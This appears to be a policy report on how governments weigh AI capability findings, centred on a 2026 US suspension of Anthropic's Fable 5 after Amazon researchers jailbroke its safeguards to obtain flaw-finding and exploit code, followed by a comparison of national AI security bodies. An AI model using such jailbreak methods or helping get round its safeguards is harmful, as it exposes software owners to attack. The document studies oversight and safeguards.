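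The force could bring together the people named in the letter before its February deadline. But hospitals and banks will need help with new software flaws long after that, so a permanent office would have to take over the work.

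## What happened in 2026 when capability findings met commercial and diplomatic interests?

Several times in 2026, US officials had to decide how to handle a powerful AI model or its developer while companies and foreign governments waited. No standing committee had that job, so whichever officials were already involved took charge. Three of the four main cases concerned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

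### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected organisations only. The model could find unknown flaws in software that human experts had studied for decades, and could on its own combine several flaws into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the model to twelve US technology and financial firms so that they could repair their systems before hackers found the same flaws. Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

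No law required Anthropic to hold the model back or consult anyone. The administration's response came mostly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. He met the heads of banks, and Vice President JD Vance questioned company heads. A government can use such meetings to quickly warn banks and find out how long their repairs will take, but it learns less from them about hospitals or water systems, which the Treasury does not oversee.

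Access to the model soon became a diplomatic matter, because foreign governments and companies wanted to use it to check their own software. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. By early June the programme had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

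To assess the firm, officials needed intelligence about its owners and suppliers, and some idea of how South Korea, an ally, would react to a refusal. The Post reported that the episode damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was soon pressing for emergency export controls.

Meanwhile the administration was drafting Executive Order 14409. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's work with the government on the order's approach dates to about the second half of April. The company says it dealt with the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies. It does not list the State Department. President Trump signed the order on 2 June after a delay. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Bessent helped get it finished.

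Agencies had 60 days to design the order's test and framework, and Anthropic released its next model seven days into that period. Even an order signed on 1 May would have set the deadline at 30 June, three weeks after the release, so the delay in signing does not explain what followed.

### What Amazon found in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged at launch, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage. The case for a public release therefore depended on the safeguards working.

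Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the findings, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent on 11 June.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given the researchers anything dangerous. It found that several less capable models, including one from a competitor, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the result had some outside support. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*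 (2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

Officials seem to have worried about what other users might get out of Fable 5. Unlike the weaker models in Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities to protect. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it did not matter that weaker models could do the same tasks. If a simple request got past part of Fable 5's safeguards, a more determined user might get further.

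Anthropic answered that it had planned for small breaches by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still reach only routine work. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, but it doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service with more time and people would fail.

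The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have since begun drafting one. Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique suggests low scores on the first two. But it might score high on the last, because the technique consisted mostly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which almost anyone could think of. An official who cared most about new capabilities would have left the model online, while one who cared most about how easily others could copy the technique would have been more worried. A shared scale would have revealed that disagreement on the first day. The companies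 drafting the scale will also be affected by its results, so the government should not simply adopt their weights.

### Twenty-four hours in Washington

Accounts differ on how the warning reached the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials told him to take it to Bessent. Politico's source said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

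Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* also names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides as participants. None of these people worked for the State Department, although the group was about to cut off users in every allied country.

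On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to several officials in three calls. Administration officials say they spent hours asking the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Amodei called the jailbreak narrow and that officials were not persuaded.

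Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. A US official told Axios that Lutnick had called Amodei at Trump's direction and, when Amodei pointed out that the models would have to go offline, replied that this was the goal.

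The more avoidable failure came before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the 9 June release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Yet the Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls during that period. If these accounts are right, one part of the government had evidence about the safeguards and another thought the situation was an emergency, but Anthropic heard no objection until customers were already using the model.

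### An export control without the other departments

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a regulation against exports that risk reaching foreign military intelligence, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

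For an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application and appeal the decision as far as the president. Kessler told a House committee in July that the Fable 5 letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). He also denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

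A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The official's statement does not establish that anyone had finished a test before Lutnick signed, about a day after Jassy's call. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

On 18 June, six days into the suspension, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access. Their questions show that little of the procedure was public.

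The legal objection is that using a model isn't the same as exporting it. Customers send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them. The essay finds this reply weak because the rules exempt finished software from the ban on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its original code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

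It can be reasonable to let one official act at once, because a 30-day review by three departments is useless if a hostile service is already using a jailbreak. Officials suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, according to a Semafor report described in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The report left it unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. But a review by several agencies can also be quick. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives ten agencies one business day when someone is already exploiting a software flaw.

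### Eighteen days

The suspension affected far more people than the letter named. Anthropic described a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software, including those with no foreign staff, lost access without notice. Partners abroad lost access to Mythos 5, the version meant for defending networks.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended on 16 June without agreement. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. The G7 leaders met in France the same week. Bessent and Lutnick stood beside Trump there while allies called for cooperation on safety standards, and Amodei urged the leaders not to "splinter" over AI regulation.

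Commerce led the technical work in Washington, with the NSA, CAISI, Cairncross, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer taking part. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that the company then made more. This was close to what an interagency body would do, and it may have improved the safeguards, but it happened when the model was already offline.

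Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But if 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for misuse. The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary customers' harmless programming requests.

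Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held that view and still rejected the first fixes, since strong safeguards can have a gap. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so the public heard its opinion only from the company it was testing and from an unnamed official.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got the model back. Agency heads gradually approved the changes, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. International partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, and on 3 July Axios reported that nobody knew when they would get it.

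In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and the safeguards.

These commitments resemble what Executive Order 14409 asks developers to do voluntarily. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The order does not allow mandatory licences, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product for 18 days may not feel free to decline the order's voluntary requests.

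The motives are much less certain than the letters and dates. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Herrera and Nolan describe growing animosity towards the company among Trump's technology advisers, including Sacks, who had accused it of seeking regulation in its own favour. Bove suggests that Anthropic wanted peace partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon has not explained why it acted. Any of these motives could be real, but the letter can be judged without them, on the evidence officials had and the procedure they followed.

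### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor because of a dispute over a military contract. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. When they could not agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

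That label is meant to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary might exploit. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied it to an American business. The label barred the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

On the contract, the department had a serious argument that voters and Congress, not a supplier, should set the limits on what the military does, and that officers need to know a tool will be available when an operation depends on it. Anthropic could answer that companies are normally free to refuse some kinds of work, and that a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The department could have settled the matter by buying from another company. The designation went further by also restricting what other companies could use.

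The dispute was about terms of use, not any finding about what Claude could do. The Defense Department wanted to buy Claude on terms that Anthropic refused, and the department also judged Anthropic a danger. In a foreign investment case, by contrast, the Director of National Intelligence writes the threat analysis and has no say in the policy. A similar rule here would have required someone outside the department to explain what an adversary could do through Anthropic. If the only answer was that the company might refuse certain uses, other agencies could have seen that this was a contract dispute.

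Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still contesting it in mid-June, Fortune reported. Elsewhere in the government, security agencies had worked with the company on Mythos since April, and the approval of 26 June let federal agencies use Mythos 5. It is hard to see how one assessment of the company's security could support both that approval and the order for every agency to stop using its models, though the government might want a supplier's best model for defending networks while keeping that supplier out of weapons systems.

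### The channel with China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. They could learn from a quick message which company was responsible and how to stop the agent. That message would have to arrive much faster than the warning to Australia about its Medicare portal.

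The US government has to agree on what happened before it can send such a message. The company's engineers may know what the agent did, while intelligence officers know whether the network belonged to a military target. Diplomats would have to judge how much to admit. The channel therefore makes an interagency assessment more necessary, because a mistaken message could be worse than a late one.

The talks could also influence what officials say publicly about risk. In his June letter, Lutnick cited Chinese military intelligence as one reason for restricting Fable 5. An official preparing to meet Chinese counterparts would have an incentive to omit that reason, or to delay announcing that a Chinese model had tried to contact a server in China. Officials could also feel pressure to make an alarming public statement, since it might help win a concession.

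The choice of lead US negotiator therefore matters, because an official who also negotiates over tariffs can trade a milder statement about AI for something unrelated. Bessent and Lutnick had already treated AI technology this way in 2025, when they tied sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to trade talks with China. These incentives do not prove that anyone has changed an assessment for the sake of the dialogue. As a simple precaution, the intelligence agencies could date and file their assessment before each round of talks, so that Congress could later compare it with what officials said.

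### How the four cases compare

| Case | Evidence about a model | Who decided | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | None at issue | Defense Department | Limits on military suppliers | Court challenge |
| Mythos Preview, April | Strong hacking ability | Anthropic on release, the administration on the partner list, Trump on the order | Voluntary cooperation | Limited access and a voluntary framework |
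| Fable 5, June | A narrow jailbreak of a very capable model | Lutnick, at Trump's direction | Export controls | 18-day suspension, then new commitments |
| China channel, September | None at issue | The two governments | Diplomatic agreement | Dialogue and incident channel |

In the Fable 5 case, a standing body would have done the most to improve the information officials had. Before the launch, it could have made sure the same people knew about both the NSA's alarm and the results of the safeguard tests. After Jassy's call, it could have asked testers to try Amazon's requests on a few other models, which would probably have taken only hours. A member from the State Department could have warned the allies, or at least argued for an exemption for those defending their networks with Mythos 5. Officials made such an exemption for American organisations two weeks later.

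It is harder to say whether better information would have changed the decision. Officials already knew that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and Lutnick wanted the models offline. If Trump had seen the comparison tests, he might have given the company a week to fix the problem, or he might have concluded that any breach of a Mythos-level model was unacceptable. The same test results could support either choice, because the decision depends on how much disruption to customers and allies a president will accept to avoid a small chance of a serious attack.

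A body with fixed members could have checked the Mythos partner list more thoroughly and brought in people who knew about hospitals and water. It could not have ordered Anthropic to hold the model back, but Anthropic held it back without an order.

An outside assessment would have helped in the March dispute, but the central question is whether a company may refuse to let the military use its product for certain lawful purposes. Congress can answer that by passing a law, and courts can rule on what existing law allows. Agency representatives could advise on the consequences but have no authority to settle the question. Likewise, the president decides whether to negotiate with China, although he would need a reliable account of an incident before using the channel.

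## How do other governments organise this judgement?

Britain, Japan, South Korea and China each have a council where the country's leaders discuss national security, and each has at least one body that tests or tracks AI. None of the four has a publicly documented, fixed route for test results to reach the council. Ministers who sit on several bodies, or a single trusted official, usually link the AI bodies to the council.

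### The United Kingdom

The UK's National Security Council is a committee of the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers who run the government. No statute protects it, and prime ministers can create and abolish such committees at will and choose their members, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The council has nevertheless existed almost continuously since 2010. County Press reported that the membership the government published in October 2024 left out the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, even though nearly all her predecessors had been permanent members. By 21 October a new version of the government's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* included her post.

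The British council has more authority than its American namesake, which only advises the president. It is a cabinet committee, and cabinet committees can take decisions that bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* page. A minister who opposes a decision there still has to carry it out.

The prime minister chairs the council, whose members include the foreign, home and defence secretaries, the finance minister and the attorney general. In May 2026 its remit still included trade and economic security, according to the UK government. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and a UK government list drawn up after he reorganised the departments mentions only defence, national security, foreign policy and resilience. The business secretary, who is also responsible for trade, sits on its resilience subcommittee but not on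 the council itself. The AI minister sits on neither, though the prime minister can invite both ministers.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists rather than politicians and said they were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, commit cyberattacks or undermine human control.

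The institute, which tests AI, belonged to the science department until Burnham abolished that department in July 2026. The institute then moved to the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The same reorganisation moved the unit that screens foreign investment from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

At the centre of government, the institute joined a new AI Taskforce, set up to transform public services and promote growth (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). The taskforce's chair, the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).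 She knows the test results and can now speak directly to the people who run AI policy. But the taskforce exists largely to get AI into use, so she may have to bring it findings that slow its main work.

The move could also drive staff away. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. That is a serious risk for a body that depends on specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

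### A letter from the testers

On 29 November 2026 the institute sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair Parliament's specialist committees, and his office published the letter that afternoon. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the institute concluded AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that it also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

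Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement on AI, which he wants the G20 countries to reach in 2027. Tony Blair's government had also used an official assessment to make a public case, in its 2002 dossier on Iraq. This time the public could read the experts' own text, and the prime minister repeated their main caveat aloud. But the passage he read gave no probability, so nobody will be able to score it later as researchers scored the Canadian intelligence forecasts. The judgement was also the institute's alone, whereas several agencies agree the Joint Intelligence Committee's judgements.

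The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the committee is meant both to "unlock the opportunities of AI" and to manage the technology safely, but does not list its members. Because Cabinet committees are groups of ministers, the institute's scientists could attend only as guests. If they were not invited, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would probably speak for them. He holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, so he would present the test results while also working for the department that promotes the industry.

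### Britain's missing law

The institute depends on companies to give it their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a government spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. Both statements can be true, because a voluntary system may work well with one developer and fail with another at the same time. When it fails, the government has no test result for the withheld model.

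Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter regulation (City AM, *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for still not having introduced a bill and proposed making the institute the regulator. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. In his November announcement, Burnham promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he did not promise a law on frontier models.

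If the institute became the regulator, it could demand a model that a company preferred to withhold. But companies might stop discussing early problems informally with scientists who could penalise them. The same body would also estimate the danger and decide what to do about it. A separate regulator that could order tests from the institute would avoid part of this problem, but it would add another body to coordinate.

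Parliament can already see some of the results. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered more than 30 systems and made no policy recommendations. The time that testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. For secret material, Parliament relies on its Intelligence and Security Committee, a statutory body that sees more than ordinary committees do and also scrutinises the prime minister's National Security Adviser, according to the Institute for Government.

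### Japan

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the National Security Council by law in 2013 and specified which ministers belong to it. The prime minister, the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign and defence ministers form a core group for diplomacy and defence. A larger meeting adds five others, including the finance minister and the minister of economy, trade and industry. A prime minister could not permanently exclude the industry ministry from the larger meeting unless the Diet amended the law.

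The choice of meeting determines who takes part. If the government treated a dangerous foreign model mainly as a defence question, the core group could discuss it without the ministers responsible for industry and finance. The council's secretariat has had an economic division since 2020, which partly makes up for their absence.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which prepares the national AI plan. The prime minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member. The act also directs the government to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to advise companies on what to do. It calls for businesses to cooperate but sets no penalties if they refuse.

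The Japan AI Safety Institute, not the headquarters, tests models. It was founded in 2024 within an agency of the industry ministry. The ministry also publishes guidelines for businesses that use AI, which it revised in March 2026, according to the World Internet Conference. Because the ministry oversees the institute and sits in the larger security meeting, test results have a short path to the council, but they would pass through a ministry whose main task is to help Japanese industry grow. The US Commerce Department is in a similar position, except that it has no regular seat on the US council.

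In Japan, the coalition agreement that brought Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to power in October 2025 promised legislation to create a national intelligence council and to turn the cabinet's intelligence office into a larger bureau. The council would be a natural place to judge which foreign groups might misuse a model, but it would still need the institute's results to know what the model could do.

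The prime minister leads both the security council and the AI headquarters, and so can combine their advice. But every minister belongs to the headquarters, so it is too large for a detailed argument about evidence. There is no well-documented case of a model's test results changing a decision by the security council.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Security Council has the strongest legal basis of the four. Article 91 of the constitution requires it to exist and to advise the president on foreign, military and domestic policies that affect national security. Abolishing it would require a constitutional amendment, which voters would have to approve in a referendum.

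South Korea's constitution leaves the membership of the National Security Council to ordinary law. The National Security Council Act names the president, the prime minister, the ministers of foreign affairs, unification and defence, and the director of the National Intelligence Service. It does not name the trade or science ministers, but the president can add members by decree. The intelligence director is a full member, unlike the US counterpart, who has no vote.

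South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, put a national AI committee under the president. Under the act as the National Assembly first passed it, the president chairs the committee and outside experts make up more than half of its members. One seat belongs to a deputy director of the National Security Office, the president's security staff. None of the other three countries' AI laws reserves such a seat for a security official. That official can tell the experts what worries the security agencies and tell the security staff when the experts disagree about a model.

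The committee is quite different from an interagency body because it includes outside experts. They bring technical knowledge that few ministries have, but some may work for companies that the committee's decisions affect. The committee also has several dozen members, so it cannot easily discuss secret intelligence. It is better suited to planning national AI policy than to deciding within a week whether a new model is dangerous.

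South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute, does the technical work. The country's AI Basic Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks themselves and to send the results to the science minister. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, ten times the figure at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The minister receives information that the US government gets only if a developer volunteers it. But the developer writes the assessment, and the science ministry also promotes the country's AI industry. The act excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, so any assessment of military systems would take place elsewhere and probably in secret. The act is less than a year old, so it is too early to judge how well the arrangement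 works.

### China

In China, the Communist Party's commissions outrank the government's ministries. President Xi Jinping leads the Central National Security Commission, which the party decided to create in 2013. The National Security Law of 2015 gives a "central leading" body the job of making and coordinating security policy but does not list its members. The commission took up AI in May 2023, when it called for better management of the security of data and AI in the official summary of a meeting.

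Two other commissions deal with AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi also leads, sets internet policy. Its office is the same organisation as the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, directs research policy, and the science ministry does its staff work. Of the systems compared here, China's has the closest formal link between a regulator and the country's top leaders.

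More is known about China's rules for companies. The World Internet Conference lists separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The technical standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern a model's output, such as political content, discrimination and the violation of people's rights, so a model could pass the test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

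Chinese researchers test for that kind of danger. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which describes tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government does not disclose what it does with such results. Outsiders do not know whether the laboratory reports to any of the commissions, whether the military and the intelligence services run their own tests, or whether the commerce ministry can object when a restriction would hurt exports. The party publishes short summaries of some meetings, but no dissents or estimates.

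The assessments may be sound despite this secrecy, and a small group with direct access to Xi could act much faster than a committee of ministries. But if officials expect Xi to prefer a particular answer, they have a reason to give it, and nobody outside can check whether they did. The secrecy also complicates the US-China channel for AI incidents, because American officials cannot easily tell whether a Chinese message reflects the view of engineers, the security services or a single party office.

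### Germany and the European Union

Germany set up its National Security Council in August 2025, when the cabinet adopted its rules of procedure. The chancellor chairs the council, which replaced an older one best known for approving arms exports. Its permanent members include the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, the interior, finance and the economy, so the economy minister can point out the commercial cost of a restriction without needing to be invited. The Federal Office for Information Security, which studies the security of AI systems, reports to the interior minister and has no seat on the council. The council meets in secret, and no published decision shows that it has considered a test of a frontier model.

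The European Union, by contrast, has legal powers over developers but no security council of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

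Neither the British institute nor the American testing office can do any of this. But the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If the AI Office found that a model could help attack power grids, the Commission could restrict the model's sale but could not order the German or French intelligence services to say who was likely to use it. Each of the 27 governments would judge the threat for itself, using different intelligence and perhaps reaching different conclusions.

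### What varies with the design

| Government | Who tests or tracks models | Is the trade or industry minister on the top security council? | What legislators can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, at the centre of government | Not on the main council, except by invitation | Published reports, and secret material through one committee |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, under the industry ministry | Yes, in the larger meeting | The national AI plan and published guidance |
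| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research institute | Not among the members named in law | The national AI plan, while developers' assessments go to the science minister |
| China | The internet regulator and state-backed laboratories | Unknown | No published assessments from the commissions |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security | Yes | Little, because the council meets in secret |
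| European Union | AI Office | No such council | Answers from the Commission to questions in the European Parliament |

None of the testing institutes is known to have its own seat on a top security council. A seat would let the testers correct a minister who overstated a result, but it could also draw them into arguments about trade and alliances. Usually a minister speaks for them instead, and the choice of minister matters. In Japan the industry minister is the likely choice, while in Britain it is a minister who works partly for the business department.

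Whether a council includes a trade or industry minister affects which mistakes it is likely to make. A council without one may restrict a model and only later discover how many companies depended on it, as happened with Fable 5's American customers. A council that always includes one will hear early what companies would lose, perhaps before anyone has established how dangerous the model is.

Legislators generally learn more about national AI plans than about particular models. A legislature that sees only a plan can question the government's aims but cannot tell whether the government ignored a warning. Britain has gone furthest in publishing its testers' own judgements, although no law requires it to continue. South Korea and the EU have laws that give officials information, but commercial secrecy limits what those officials can pass on.

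The World Internet Conference found a similar imbalance when it compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were better prepared in their institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation and checking that companies comply. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Much of the writing team worked at Chinese institutions. The study also left out military uses, so it cannot show how security councils treat AI in private. Still, it suggests that many governments have found it easier to create a committee than to supply it with evidence.

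## Would fixed members, a central chair and a statute improve the assessment of AI?

Even a well-designed committee cannot assess a model that nobody has tested properly, but its rules determine who sees the test results, who summarizes them and whether the work continues under a new president. Two bills from 2026 would write some of these rules into US law. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), from the House Science Committee, would give the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, a basis in law.

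### Fixed members

If the law had given the State Department a fixed seat, it would have joined the discussions about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without anyone having to think of inviting it.

A fixed list of members is a problem because it reflects the danger lawmakers had in mind when they wrote it. The lists in the two bills differ considerably, even though the bills came within a year of each other.

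| Office | Role under Warner's bill | Role under the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, including its standards institute | Appoints members | Runs the testing center |
| Homeland Security | Appoints members through CISA | Consulted |
| Defense | Appoints members through the NSA | Consulted |
| Treasury | Appoints members | Not named |
| Energy | Not named | Consulted |
| White House science office | Not named | Consulted |
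| State | Not named | Not named |
| Health and Human Services | Not named | Not named |

Warner's list of members suits a year when models became good at hacking, since it includes the three agencies that Executive Order 14409 put in charge of designing the government's cyber test. But the Senate bill also requires the board to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to public health, and the health department would not be a member.

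Both bills leave some room for additions. Under the House bill, the center's director may consult any other agency that seems relevant, and under Warner's bill, the commerce secretary could appoint a virologist from a university. The virologist would know the science but could not speak for the health department or tell the board what the department knows about vaccine stocks.

Australia's assessments board has a better rule, which lets its chair add people for a single assessment but not remove the regular members. A US law could copy that rule and name in advance the departments that join for biological, nuclear or cyber cases. The regular members would still need to see the first test results for every model, because nobody knows what kind of danger a new model poses before seeing those results.

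A seat also carries less influence if someone else controls the votes. Warner's board would decide by majority. Five officials would each choose "one or more" government members, with no upper limit, and one of the five, the commerce secretary, would also choose all the outside experts. The commerce secretary could therefore appoint enough people to form a majority.

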